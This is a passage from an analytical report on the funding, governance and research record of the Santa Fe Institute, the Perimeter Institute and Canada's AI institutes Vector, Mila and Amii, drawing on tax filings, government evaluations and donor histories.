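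The physicist Philip Anderson and the economist Kenneth Arrow, both Nobel laureates, led the 1987 meeting, at which ten economists and ten of the institute's scientists talked for two weeks. Reed then committed $1 million over four years, and W. Brian Arthur, an economist at Stanford, came to lead the programme as the institute's first resident fellow.

Arthur's best-known problem, published in 1994, is named after El Farol, a bar down the road from the institute's first campus. A hundred people each decide whether to go on a given night, and the bar is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. If they all believe a forecast of 40, everyone goes, and if they all believe a forecast of 80, nobody does. Any forecast they all share is therefore wrong, whereas economists usually assumed that everyone could reason their way to the same correct one. Arthur gave each simulated customer several rules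 of thumb and let them follow whichever had recently worked best. Attendance hovered around 60, although the people in the bar kept changing. Traders in a financial market face a similar difficulty, since the price depends on what they all expect it to be.

This basic research grew out of a sponsor's question. The question's breadth helped, since Reed was asking what was wrong with the economists' approach, and a better answer would have been useful to anyone, not just Citicorp. It also helped that the institute could have survived a quarrel with the bank, because Citicorp's $250,000 a year was the same as the Department of Energy's and the NSF's contributions.

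The sponsor still influenced the agenda. Immunology and cognition were also candidates for a programme, but economics got one first because someone offered to pay for it. Li Vigni goes further in *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute*, arguing that the institute's fundraising tends to turn science into a commodity and that its theory of adaptive systems promotes a Darwinian, capitalist view of the economy. El Farol only weakly supports the second charge, because its customers do not reach the neat equilibrium that defenders of markets usually like.

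The programme has outlived its first sponsor by decades, and in 2026 the institute's press launched a fourth volume of *The Economy as an Evolving Complex System*. Casey Cox of SFI Press says that once-disparaged approaches, including network economics and the study of people with limited rationality, are increasingly mainstream. That is the institute's own judgement, and psychologists and behavioural economists deserve much of the credit for the acceptance of limited rationality. It is less clear what Citicorp gained from the programme. Its successor, Citigroup, needed a federal rescue in 2008, though by then it had different leaders and problems.

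### The 2008 cuts and the large gifts since

The same crisis threatened the institute. Grant reported in *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times* that about two-thirds of the institute's income came from private donors and companies and the rest from government grants. Its revenue in 2007 was a little over $11 million. West, who then led the institute, froze all staff salaries, suspended the renovation of a conference room and renegotiated the fees paid to visiting scientists and speakers. He called this "a preemptive strike" because the budget was not in immediate danger.

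An institute with few permanent commitments can make such cuts quickly, because it can invite fewer visitors without closing a department. But visitors also do much of the research, so deep cuts would soon have hurt the science. The institute did not end up needing deep cuts. It began choosing Omidyar fellows in 2009, and by 2011 its revenue was $11.3 million, about what it had been before the crisis.

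Its income has since become larger and much less regular, as the tax filings show:

| Year | Gifts and grants ($ million) | Total revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9.8 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 47.0 |
| 2021 | 53.9 | 57.8 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| 2022 | 8.4 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 83.1 |
| 2023 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 16.7 | 49.6 |
| 2024 | 47.3 | 51.8 | 17.0 | 84.4 |

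In 2021 the investor Bill Miller gave the Santa Fe Institute $50 million, the largest single donation in its history. American nonprofits generally record a promised gift in the year of the promise, even if the money arrives later, so the deficits of 2022 and 2023 are less alarming than they look. But net assets fell in 2023 by more than four times that year's deficit, which suggests that the institute wrote down a pledge or some other asset.

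The Santa Fe Institute's spending rose by about 40 percent between 2021 and 2024, but it is still far less financially secure than the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose endowment covers about two-thirds of its expenses. Santa Fe has net assets of $84.4 million, including buildings. Even if it could invest all of that, a payout rate of 4.5 percent would yield $3.8 million, or 22 percent of its 2024 expenses.

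Investors play a large part in running the institute. Miller chaired the board from 2005 to 2009, and the president, David Krakauer, holds a professorship that Miller endowed. In April 2025 the trustees elected Ian McKinnon, who runs a family investment firm, as chair and Sam Peters of ClearBridge Investments as vice-chair, according to Santa Fe Institute's *SFI Board of Trustees names new chair and vice chair* (2025). They also renewed Krakauer's contract for five years. Donors can shape what such an institute does, but one of Miller's conditions was unusually generous. Under the terms described in Santa Fe Institute's *Miller Scholarship*, the visiting scholars he pays for must bring perspectives "complementary or orthogonal" to the institute's mission.

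### Did complexity science deliver?

In "From Complexity to Perplexity", a 1995 article in *Scientific American*, the journalist John Horgan accused the institute of promising far more than it had produced, and found insiders who agreed. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist and early trustee, complained of "tremendous hype" and said that some theorists had too high a "mouth-to-brain ratio". Horgan was especially hard on artificial life, the study of the principles of living things through computer programs that behave like them. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited the institute twice, called it "fact-free science".

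The serious point behind the insults is that a simulation can reproduce a pattern for the wrong reasons. If a program with three simple rules produces something that looks like a flock of birds, those rules are sufficient to produce the pattern, but real birds may follow others. Only observations of birds can settle which rules they follow, and an institute without laboratories can leave that question open for years.

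Its leaders partly accepted this. In its 1996 call for postdoctoral fellows, the institute promised special consideration to applicants whose projects included experiments or data collection elsewhere. Ellen Goldberg, a microbiologist who became president that year, encouraged theorists to work with experimentalists. The culture changed more slowly. By Li Vigni's count, 19 of 26 researchers and students in 2001 came from physics, computer science or mathematics. George Gumerman, an archaeologist, had written to Gell-Mann after an early workshop to question the assumption that archaeologists had everything to learn from the institute's experts and nothing to teach them.

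Jerry Sabloff, the Santa Fe Institute's president from 2009 to 2015, gave a fuller defence. He credited its scientists with foundational contributions to evolutionary computation, computational immunology, network theory and the study of how social and economic activity changes with scale, among other fields. He also said that dozens of centres now do similar work, many of them founded by people with ties to Santa Fe. Li Vigni confirms that such centres have spread and attributes this partly to their low cost, since a complexity institute mainly needs offices, computers and a travel budget.

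The institute's bibliometric evidence is weak. The Santa Fe Institute counts more than 63,000 citations of its research since 2010, but many of its authors also work for universities that can count the same papers. A comparison with the same scientists' other work would make the total more informative. In a better study, covering the whole field, Sebastian Grauwin, Pablo Jensen and colleagues in 2012 mapped about 215,000 papers on complex systems by the references they shared. They found that computational techniques and particular ideas such as self-organization, rather than a universal theory, held the field together.

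That result suggests the institute fell short of its early ambition to create "a general science of complexity". Li Vigni has argued elsewhere that the institute failed to establish complexity as a discipline, although its vocabulary of networks, tipping points and emergence spread widely. Horgan was right about the grand theory, but he dismissed the tools too quickly. Pines described a more modest aim, to help new fields grow where universities could not, and the institute did rather well by that standard. Researchers on networks now work in ordinary departments of physics, sociology and computer science.

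### Intelligence and AI

The institute has worked on machine learning almost from the start. In 1986 it co-sponsored a workshop on adaptive neural networks at Los Alamos. John Holland, who became involved with the institute that year, had invented genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by mutation and selection. Melanie Mitchell, a resident professor, studies whether AI systems form concepts and analogies as people do. She has recently worked with Kaleda Denton, a postdoctoral fellow trained in biology whom she met at the institute. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group on intelligence at Google, joined the external faculty in 2025.

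In 2026 the Santa Fe Institute reported work on whether deep learning models recognize three-dimensional shapes as humans do, on a simple baseline for AI forecasting, and on what researchers can learn about artificial general intelligence from natural intelligence. This research suits an institute that spends so little on computing, because its scientists can test models that others have built. They could not train a large model themselves, and they depend on companies for access to the most capable ones.

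## The Perimeter Institute: a founding gift that drew in public money

The Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics, in Waterloo, Ontario, began with the kind of gift that Santa Fe's founders had hoped for. In 2000 Mike Lazaridis, co-founder of the BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, gave C$100 million to start it. That was about a third of his wealth at the time, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Mix of Private and Public Funds That Built a Physics Powerhouse*. His colleagues Jim Balsillie and Doug Fregin each gave C$10 million. Lazaridis wanted the institute to study relativity and quantum mechanics, which had fascinated him as an engineering student at the University of Waterloo, according to *Solving the universe* in Maclean's.

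At a payout rate of 4.5 percent, these gifts of C$120 million would have yielded C$5.4 million a year, enough on their own to pay for a modest institute. But the governments of Canada and Ontario have since promised Perimeter nearly C$500 million. Lazaridis's own gifts come to C$170 million, as Dufour notes in *Why PMs love to visit PI* (2025).

### Who gave what, and when

Most of the public amounts below come from Perimeter Institute's *Public Partners*, which lists government grants since 2002. The table leaves out a few small grants, mostly for outreach.

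| Year | Source | C$ million | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Lazaridis, Balsillie, Fregin | 100, 10, 10 | Founding gifts |
| 2002 | Canada | 30.6 | 25 over five years, 5.6 for infrastructure |
| 2002 | Ontario | 26.6 | 15 over three years, 5.6 for infrastructure, 6.0 shared with a sister institute |
| 2006 | Ontario | 50 | Long-term support |
| 2007 | Canada | 50 | Five years |
| 2008 | Lazaridis | 50 | Further gift |
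| 2009 | Canada, Ontario | 10 each | Larger building |
| 2011 | Canada, Ontario | 50 each | Five years |
| 2016 | Canada, Ontario | 50 each | Five years |
| 2022 | Canada, Ontario | 20, 24 | Two years |
| 2024 | Canada, Ontario | 34.4, 36 | To March 2029; three years, to 2027 |

Perimeter had been doing research for barely a year when it received its first public money. It was seeking C$100 million from governments at the time, according to *Perimeter secures provincial and federal funding* in the Canadian science-policy newsletter Research Money. Ontario's 2006 commitment took it past that target. The City of Waterloo gave the land for the institute's building, which opened in 2004.

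The Perimeter Institute announced its current federal and Ontario funding agreements together in 2024. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database shows that the federal agreement runs for four years and eight months, so Ottawa's contribution fell from C$10 million a year to about C$7.4 million. Ontario's stayed at C$12 million a year.

### Why a private gift made public money easier

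Perimeter had more than C$100 million in private money, so it was unlikely to fold when a public grant ended. In Research Money's *Ontario government commits $100 million to Waterloo Institutes*, Tim McTiernan, a senior official in Ontario's research ministry, said that the province made its 2006 decision independently of Lazaridis's newest pledge, but he acknowledged that the donor's example had provided "the scope and critical mass". Two years later, the province's research minister credited Lazaridis more openly, saying in Physics Today's *Mike Lazaridis Donates Additional $50 Million to Perimeter INSTITUTE* (2008) that Lazaridis's commitment had informed and inspired Ontario's support for research.

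Howard Burton, the institute's first director, gave more of the credit to an outside review. The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), which funds most university physics in Canada, had commissioned the review after Perimeter's first five years. The reviewers gave the institute top marks and recommended more federal money. Burton told Research Money in 2007 that their endorsement was "the leading term of the equation", though a director would naturally prefer that explanation. Lobbying also helped. A Toronto research alliance had pressed the federal parties during the 2005–06 election campaign, and the Liberals promised C$50 million. The Liberals lost, but the Conservatives honoured the promise the following year.

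Each promise also made the next one easier. The Liberals hoped theirs would draw in money from Ontario and private donors. Ontario's 2006 budget cited a new C$50 million commitment from Lazaridis and his wife, Ophelia, and Ottawa matched Ontario in 2007. Lazaridis had still not said when he would pay. The gift became public only in June 2008, and when Research Money asked the institute whether it was the one from 2006, the institute did not reply by the deadline. Private money had come first in 2000, but this time the governments made their commitments while the donor's payment was uncertain.

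Ottawa later wrote the principle into its contracts. Its agreement for 2012 to 2017 required Perimeter to raise at least one dollar from other sources for each federal dollar. Perimeter raised C$2.56 for each federal dollar, according to the *Evaluation of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2017), which the consultants KPMG conducted for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that pays the grant. That figure includes money from Ontario. KPMG also reported that governments provided 53.5 percent of Perimeter's funding. If both figures cover the same money, about C$1.66 of the C$2.56 was private and the other 90 cents was public.

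The governments ask for reports and evaluations but leave the decisions to Perimeter. Its board has final authority over the institute's structure and development. The federal department spends half to three-quarters of one employee's time on the agreement. The institute's *2024/25 Annual Report Supplement*, which the director submits to Ontario's minister, reports on eight objectives, including "moonshot research" and a good return on investment. Neither government specifies which theories to pursue, so the money works much like a block grant.

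Public funding has still affected what the institute does. Outreach was one of three objectives in the 2012 federal agreement, and Perimeter now trains physics teachers, runs a summer school for teenagers and produces classroom materials. It spent C$3.1 million on outreach and communications in 2023–24, about 9 percent of its budget. It has also moved the end of its financial year from July to March to match its funders' financial year.

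### What the endowment could pay for

Perimeter has put most private gifts into its endowment and used public money for operations. Burton explained in 2006 that he had worried about drawing down the endowment far enough to threaten the institute's future. The table shows what a 4.5 percent payout would have covered at three dates.

| Period | Endowment (C$ million) | Yield at 4.5 percent | Yearly budget | Share covered |
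|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 200 | 9.0 | about 20 | 45 percent |
| 2019 | 348 | 15.7 | 30 to 34 | 46 to 52 percent |
| 2023–24 | 437 | 19.7 | 36.0 | 55 percent |

Perimeter's endowment is now roughly large enough to cover its 2007 budget, but the budget has grown by 80 percent since then. To cover today's spending, Perimeter would need an endowment of about C$800 million.

In 2023–24, the Perimeter Institute received C$22.7 million in grants and donations, of which C$17.0 million came from governments, according to its *Summarized Financial Statements* (2025). It needed another C$13.3 million from its investments to cover its budget, about 3 percent of their value. Without the government money, it would have needed C$30.4 million, or 7 percent, which would steadily erode the endowment unless returns were unusually good. Perimeter could survive by drawing 4.5 percent instead, but it would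 have to cut its budget by about 30 percent.

A fixed-term grant also loses value in ways that an endowment need not. Ottawa paid C$10 million a year from 2007 to 2022 while Canadian prices rose by roughly a third. Grant terms also became shorter, falling from five years to two in 2022 and, in Ontario's case, to three in 2024. Perimeter reports in its *Financials* that it has begun drawing more heavily on its endowment to keep its research at the same level. Its investments returned 14 percent that year, which made the change easier. Tenured professors may stay for 30 years, so a three-year grant is a poor basis for hiring them, but the endowment makes those appointments reasonably safe.

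According to Perimeter Institute's *Summary of Operating Costs*, Ontario's agreement lasts until 2027 and the federal government's until 2029. Because the agreements end in different years, the institute should have time to adjust if one lapses.

### Independent postdocs and rival theories

By March 2025 Perimeter had 27 research professors, 20 associate professors with cross-appointments at Canadian universities, 70 postdoctoral researchers and 78 resident doctoral students, who earn their degrees through universities. It also had 48 visiting research chairs and 81 visiting fellows. Professors have no classroom teaching duties, though some teach under their university appointments. Michael Duschenes, then the institute's managing director, told Inside Philanthropy in 2019 that Perimeter recruits people when they become available rather than filling a set number of posts, and that it can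 organize a workshop within weeks.

The postdocs are the most unusual part of the arrangement. In most physics departments, a postdoc works on a professor's project and depends on that professor's grant. Perimeter pays its postdocs itself, and they choose their own problems and answer to no faculty member. The institute has more than twice as many postdocs as full-time professors. For one recent intake, 1,306 people applied and 15 started.

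This freedom was part of an early plan to support unpopular approaches. According to a history by the Perimeter Institute, it opened in 2001 with nine scientists, and its first recruits came from rival camps in quantum gravity. Rob Myers worked on string theory, which treats particles as vibrations of tiny strings and had by far the larger following. Lee Smolin had helped found loop quantum gravity, in which space comes in tiny indivisible units. Smolin says in The Walrus' *Perimeter’s Heart* that when approaches compete, "you don't choose, you just get the best people on both sides". Laurent Freidel, who joined soon after, told the Perimeter Institute that he had found "no permanent positions, no orthodoxy".

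The institute introduced tenure in 2007. It is less clear how much more orthodox its research became as a result. Quantum gravity and quantum foundations, the study of what quantum mechanics implies about reality, are still among Perimeter's nine research fields. Its faculty chair, Bianca Dittrich, works on approaches related to loop quantum gravity. But the institute has also grown in areas common in large physics departments, such as cosmology, particle physics and quantum matter. In 2018 it opened a laboratory that applies machine learning to quantum physics, in partnership with start-ups.

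An institute can keep a field on its list long after it stops hiring in that field, so we would need a count of appointments by approach to settle the matter. Perimeter's researchers do face pressure toward mainstream work. The institute monitors their citations, and an unpopular theory has few people to cite it. Postdocs also have to find their next jobs, mostly at universities that never promised to hire from both sides.

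### What the federal evaluators found

The 2017 evaluation was favourable and made no recommendations. KPMG interviewed only seven people: three of Perimeter's managers, two members of its board and two officials who managed its grant. It relied on a 2016 evaluation, commissioned by Perimeter under its funding agreement, to assess the science. That evaluation included surveys of researchers, partner organizations, students, teachers and the public. Between 83 and 100 percent of the researchers surveyed, depending on the field, said the institute had improved Canada's research capacity. KPMG conceded that its interviewees might be biased but considered the problem minor, a lenient judgment given that all seven had a stake in the result.

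The department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, did more extensive research for its next review, *Evaluations of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics and the Institute* (2021). The review also covered the Institute for Quantum Computing, which Lazaridis helped to establish within the University of Waterloo in 2002. The evaluators held 45 interviews across the two institutes, compared them with similar bodies elsewhere and analysed publications. At Perimeter, 31 professors and 81 students and postdocs answered surveys.

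The strongest evidence came from citations. Perimeter had 4.7 percent of its papers among the world's most cited 1 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for Canadian physics and space science as a whole. The evaluators calculated that without Perimeter's papers, Canada would have fallen from first to fourth on this measure in 2019.

The first comparison is impressive, though a selective institute should do better than a whole country's average. The second exaggerates Perimeter's effect because it assumes that none of the authors would have written those papers at another Canadian institution, when some already held university posts. The survey results deserve even less weight, since 71 percent of the professors said their research had solved a long-standing question or challenge.

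The evaluators' case studies are more informative. Perimeter's theorists built mathematical models and analysis software for the Event Horizon Telescope, the network of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's surroundings in 2019. Others wrote algorithms for CHIME, a radio telescope in British Columbia that searches for fast radio bursts, which are brief, bright signals from distant galaxies. The algorithms made the search 100 times faster. By the time of the evaluation, CHIME had found more than 1,000 bursts, while all other telescopes combined had found 79.

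Both successes came from theorists who worked closely with an instrument, and both produced results within a few years. The evaluators chose strong gravity, cosmology, quantum matter and quantum information for their case studies. They left out quantum gravity and quantum foundations, the fields closest to the institute's original aim and the hardest to assess. They also recommended that Perimeter and the department develop ways to track the institute's effects on experiments and private companies. That is a fair request from a department of industry, but it would add another reason to prefer work with visible results.

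Perimeter's scientists have continued to do well by ordinary measures. The institute counted 8,860 papers and 521,445 citations by March 2025. That year, Perimeter scientists worked with the Institute for Quantum Computing and foreign partners to carry out the first quantum simulation of a particle theory in two dimensions using qudits, units of quantum information with more than two levels, according to Perimeter Institute's *Our story*. The foundation of the late investor Jim Simons has chosen Perimeter's Jaume Gomis to lead an international collaboration on physical quantities that cannot be measured at a single point, according to the Simons Foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Explores Defects in Physics* (2026).

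### One fortune and two governments

Perimeter's dependence on Lazaridis looked most dangerous just after his 2008 gift. Research in Motion's shares peaked that summer and lost most of their value over the next four years. But Lazaridis had already given C$150 million, so the institute did not have to rely on what remained of his fortune. It would have been in a much worse position if he had instead promised C$10 million a year for life.

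Finding donors to replace a founder is still difficult. Perimeter's fundraisers told Inside Philanthropy that theoretical physics mystifies many donors, and that an institute that grants no degrees has few alumni to ask. In 2019 they were raising about C$6 million a year. According to Perimeter's donor list, the largest gift from outside the founding group is C$20 million from the developer Carlo Fidani for work on cosmology.

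A change in how Ottawa distributes research money has so far affected Perimeter more than changes of government have. Politicians from both main parties evidently like being seen there, and Dufour records visits or announcements by four prime ministers, from Jean Chrétien at the groundbreaking in 2002 to Justin Trudeau in 2016. The federal cut in 2024 came under the same Liberal government that had renewed the grant in 2016, when it moved Perimeter into the Strategic Science Fund, a programme for independent nonprofits in which Perimeter is one of several recipients.

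### Would university physics have had the money?

Lazaridis might have given something to a university anyway, since by 2006 he had committed about C$50 million to the University of Waterloo's Institute for Quantum Computing. But he wanted an independent institute for theoretical physics, and nothing suggests that C$170 million was available to ordinary physics departments. It is harder to tell whether the public money would otherwise have gone to universities. The first C$25 million from Ottawa came through NSERC, where university physicists also apply for grants. Later grants came from other budgets that could also have paid for university research. KPMG asked only seven insiders what would have happened without Perimeter, and they thought university research would have been good but scattered.

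Universities have benefited in return. Perimeter shares its 20 associate professors with Canadian universities, and it says such joint posts have helped seven universities hire outstanding scientists, many of whom they could not have hired alone. Another 101 researchers, mostly at Canadian universities, can visit regularly as affiliates. Perimeter's professors also compete little for the grants that university physicists rely on. From 2015 to 2019 they won only C$2 million of NSERC's main research grants. They can apply for these grants only through a university post, and the money then goes to the university. They cannot spend it on postdocs, who made up 60 percent of Perimeter's resident researchers in 2019–20.

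The Institute for Quantum Computing is a rough comparison because it had the same patron and was in the same city, but had a university host. Its direct federal support, C$10 million a year after 2009, later fell to C$5 million, and Ontario's operating grant ended in 2018–19. Perimeter's support from both governments held steady over that period. But the Institute for Quantum Computing could apply for a much wider range of grants, and between 2014 and 2020 it raised C$153 million from other sources, about five times what it received from the federal department. Much of its work is experimental, so it can seek equipment grants and industrial contracts that a theoretical institute would struggle to win, with or without a university host.

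## Vector, Mila and Amii: nonprofit AI institutes joined to universities

Canada's three national AI institutes, Vector in Toronto, Mila in Montreal and Amii in Edmonton, are nonprofits with their own boards and budgets, but universities employ their professors and enrol their students. The federal government made them the centres of its AI research in 2017, when Canada became the first country to announce a national AI strategy.

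The federal government ran the strategy through CIFAR, formerly the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and gave it C$125 million for the first five years. CIFAR was founded in 1982 and began its first AI programme in 1983. Unlike the institute in Princeton, it leaves its researchers at their own universities and brings them together in programmes that run for five-year terms. According to an evaluation by ISED (2022), the industry department that also pays Perimeter's grant, CIFAR passed 93 percent of the strategy's money to the three institutes.

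Mila grew out of Yoshua Bengio's laboratory at the Université de Montréal and became a joint venture with McGill University. Amii began in 2002 as a machine-learning centre at the University of Alberta. Toronto had Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, but no comparable institute, so governments and companies created Vector in 2017.

The neural network research that made Canada famous in AI mostly predates the strategy. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, all CIFAR fellows, received the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for it in 2019. Their success is a good argument for CIFAR's early and patient support of university professors, but we can learn little from it about the institutes.

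### How a chair works

Most of the first phase's money, C$86.5 million, was for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. An institute nominates a researcher, CIFAR approves the choice, and the researcher gets five years of funding, which CIFAR can renew. For example, David Duvenaud, a Vector member who works on AI safety at the University of Toronto, had his chair renewed in 2026, according to The Logic. A chair like his divides the duties of a research host as follows.

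| What the researcher needs | Who provides it |
|---|---|
| Employment and basic salary | The university |
| Extra salary | The chair grant |
| Admission and degrees for students | The university |
| Pay for students | The chair grant, other research grants and scholarships |
| Computing | The institute and national research clusters |
| Rules on who owns inventions | The university, or a contract with a company |

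Ownership of inventions varies most. Vector has chairs at both the University of Waterloo, which lets its researchers own what they invent, and the University of British Columbia, which generally claims ownership. A company that pays for a project or employs a chair part-time usually negotiates its own terms.

CIFAR had named 114 chairs by the end of 2021 (CIFAR 2021), so the C$86.5 million came to about C$760,000 each, or C$150,000 a year. ISED found that 42 percent of one institute's spending on chairs between 2019 and 2021 went to graduate students and 40 percent to extra salary for the chairs. At those rates, a typical chair had a little over C$60,000 a year for extra salary and about the same for students, enough to support perhaps two of them. Most chairs also need other grants, and 84 percent of those who answered ISED's survey had money from the federal research councils.

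This arrangement gives an institute far more students than it could recruit by itself. Mila's *Leading in a New Era* reports 1,222 student researchers in October 2025, and Vector had 1,043 graduate researchers the following spring. By comparison, Perimeter had 78 resident doctoral students. But a university must want to hire the researcher, so departments keep much of their control over who can do the work.

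Computing has been the weakest part of the arrangement. In 2021 the federal government set aside C$40 million for computers dedicated to AI research. The institutes wanted quick access, but the national body in charge had to agree with many parties on what to buy and how to share it. Most steps ran one to two years late, according to ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025). The first cluster, TamIA, opened at Université Laval in April 2025. By then, large language models had greatly increased demand, and the government had promised another C$2 billion for AI computing. The government's grants database also shows agreements through 2028–29 for further research clusters at Vector and Mila.

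### Who pays and who governs

The Vector figures in the table come from Vector Institute's *2024-25 Financials*, and the Mila figures are the public funding that Mila declared in a federal registration in July 2025, as published by the Investigative Journalism Foundation.

| Source | Vector (C$ million) | Mila (C$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa, through CIFAR | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Ottawa, directly from ISED | 5.0 | 5.9 |
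| Province | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| All other revenue | 14.6 | 36.2 |
| Total | 36.9 | 57.2 |

Industry partners gave Vector C$9.1 million, a quarter of its revenue. Mila's other revenue includes industry contracts and rent, and probably more government money than the registration shows. Mila's *2024-25 Impact Report* attributes 62.5 percent of revenue to the largest source, presumably government grants. ISED's evaluators put the share of revenue from non-federal sources at 53 percent for Mila, 52 percent for Vector and 47 percent for Amii, the only one below the 50 percent target.

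None of the three has anything like Perimeter's endowment. Vector had net assets of C$48.4 million in March 2025, a little more than it had spent that year. It ran a deficit of C$5.9 million, nearly all of it due to the new computing project. It spent C$12.6 million on research operations and academic partnerships, and C$15.5 million on helping start-ups grow and helping companies and hospitals adopt AI. These figures understate the spending on its research, because the professors' basic salaries appear in the universities' accounts.

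Vector's board includes people from its sponsors and its partner universities. The chair, Ed Clark, used to run TD Bank, a platinum sponsor, and Michael Serbinis founded League, a smaller sponsor. Leah Cowen and Charmaine Dean have led research at the universities of Toronto and Waterloo. Vector and Mila each have a president who runs the organization and a separate director who leads the science. Mila's scientific director, Hugo Larochelle, previously led Google's AI laboratory in Montreal.

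Ottawa can influence the institutes without choosing their research topics, because its agreements set targets. One target for Mila's federal commercialization money is that employees of partner organizations become better able to develop, use or sell AI. The federal agreements also limit operating and maintenance costs to 15 percent. The chair money comes under a separate agreement with CIFAR and has fewer conditions.

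### What companies get for their money

In 2024–25 the Vector Institute had 32 main sponsors, including banks, retailers, accounting firms, Google and Nvidia. They paid an average of roughly C$280,000 each and in return get training, events, joint projects and help with hiring. Its *Annual report 2025-26* counts 17 joint projects and 5,343 people trained that year. Sponsors can recruit at its career fair, and a new service for hard-to-fill senior jobs filled 38 percent of them in its first year.

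Access to recruits is probably worth the most, since good machine-learning engineers are harder for a bank to find than consultants who can explain AI. Mila offers similar services to its 176 partners, and more than 100 of its students did industry internships in 2024–25.

Most of Vector's sponsors want to apply methods that already work, whereas Citicorp paid for basic research at the Santa Fe Institute. Helping sponsors apply existing methods is a reasonable service to sell, but it won't fund ten years of research that leads to no product.

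### What the evaluators found

ISED has evaluated both phases of the strategy. For the 2022 review, which also covered the rest of CIFAR's federal funding, its staff held 31 interviews, did five case studies and surveyed researchers, of whom 30 percent responded. For the second review, they held 38 interviews, did four case studies and surveyed chairs and companies separately. Sixty percent of the chairs responded, but only 20 to 30 percent of the institutes' industry partners did.

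In March 2021 there were 105 active chairs, of whom CIFAR classed 55 as recruited and 50 as retained. The institutes' members supervised 1,431 students and postdocs, up from 504 three years earlier. The second review found further growth.

| Measure | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs, 2023–24 | 129 | 135 by March 2026 |
| Graduates supervised by chairs, 2023–24 | 310 | 160 |
| Active research teams, 2023–24 | 360 | 150 |
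| Peer-reviewed publications per year | 1,164 to 1,402 | 550 |

The institutes clearly grew, but they doubled their targets so easily that the targets are a weak test. AI research was also booming everywhere. ISED cites rankings by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, in which Canada had 10 percent of the world's most elite AI researchers in 2019, second to the United States. By 2022 its share had fallen to 3 percent and its rank to sixth. Canada kept adding researchers, but other countries added them faster.

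The evidence on retention is suggestive. In the second survey, 61 percent of chairs said they had considered a post abroad, and 42 percent said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. But those who considered a post may not have been offered one, and people who depend on a grant have a reason to call it essential. Comparing the chairs with similar professors who had no chair would have shown more about how many the programme kept in Canada, but ISED did not do this.

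All 38 people interviewed for the second review managed the strategy, advised on it or received money from it, which is the same problem KPMG's interviews at Perimeter had. In the first review, ISED found double-counting and implausibly high values in CIFAR's data, and could not survey most students because it had no contact details for them. ISED also quoted a favourable figure on the migration of AI workers. The figure came from the *Pan Canadian AI Strategy Impact Assessment Report* (2020), a report by Accenture and CIFAR whose contributors include Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR.

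### Foreign companies and commercial pressure

Critics of the strategy worry that Canada pays for the research while foreign companies collect the profits. ISED's own evaluators wrote that many Canadian AI firms sell their intellectual property or move abroad, and that American companies dominate acquisitions. Some chairs also work for foreign companies. Sanja Fidler, a co-founder of Vector, is a professor in Toronto and a vice-president at Nvidia.

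CIFAR presents the arrival of foreign companies as a success. In an announcement of new chairs, Sandusky (2021) mentioned that more than 30 international technology companies had opened AI laboratories in Montreal. Supporters can argue that a professor with a part-time job at Google in Montreal is better for Canada than one who has moved to California. ISED's interviewees named such joint posts as one reason researchers came. Vector reports that 91 percent of employed graduates from the master's programmes it recognizes stayed in Ontario.

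The researchers have mostly stayed in Canada, but ownership of what they build has been harder to keep there. In the second survey, 23 percent of chairs reported that they had been granted patents, and 68 percent of the chairs' intellectual property had protection in other countries. These figures don't settle whether ownership has left Canada, because a Canadian owner would want foreign patents too. Most academic AI research is also published openly, so companies in any country can use it, wherever the author lives.

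A second complaint is that the research has done too little for the rest of the economy. *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy*, from the Toronto policy institute The Dais, argues that Canada's lead in research has not produced broad gains in innovation or productivity. Only 4.7 percent of Canadian firms had adopted AI by 2024, which placed Canada 28th in the OECD. It seems unfair to blame the three institutes for this, since ISED's evaluators also pointed to cautious investors, a lack of skilled workers and firms that could not see a use for AI.

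The government had already responded by paying for more commercial work. Its 2021 budget gave C$162.2 million over ten years to attract and keep academics, and C$185 million over about five years for commercialization through the institutes and industry groups. If the money was spread evenly, commercialization got more than twice as much each year as academic talent. Researchers who fear commercial pressure can fairly cite that ratio. The best reply is that the chair grants remain flexible. ISED's interviewees said that five years of stable money let chairs move quickly into new subjects, such as AI safety.

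### The 2026 renewal and work without a sponsor

The chairs programme is still growing. In May CIFAR (2026) and the federal government announced C$24 million for new and renewed chairs at nine universities, bringing the total to 143, according to BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent*. Mila announced five more appointments among its members in October. A new federal strategy, which replaces the 2017 one, expands the programme further. In University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*, Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, welcomed the expansion as much-needed support for universities.

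The institutes' other funding is less certain. CIFAR's federal funding for the chairs runs to 2031, but Mila's commercialization agreement has already been extended once and ends in 2026–27. In February, Quebec gave Mila another C$36 million. The province's economy minister said in Mila's (2026) announcement that supporting AI research and training was essential "to create wealth and maintain our global competitiveness".

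ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) puts protecting Canadians first among its six pillars, though three of the others concern prosperity, infrastructure and helping Canadian AI companies grow. The federal government supports safety research mainly through the Canadian AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR runs the institute's research programme, co-chaired by Catherine Régis, a law professor and Mila member. Five professors and four postdocs from Vector joined the programme in 2025–26. Others at Vector, including Duvenaud, work on safety with other funding.

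A professor who already holds a chair therefore has considerable freedom to do work that no company wants. The university pays the basic salary, often with tenure, and the chair grant supports a couple of students on whatever the professor thinks important. CIFAR doesn't seem to favour one view of AI's risks either. It renewed Jeff Clune's chair in the same round as Duvenaud's. Clune had recently co-founded a company that is trying to build self-improving AI and that investors valued at US$4 billion.

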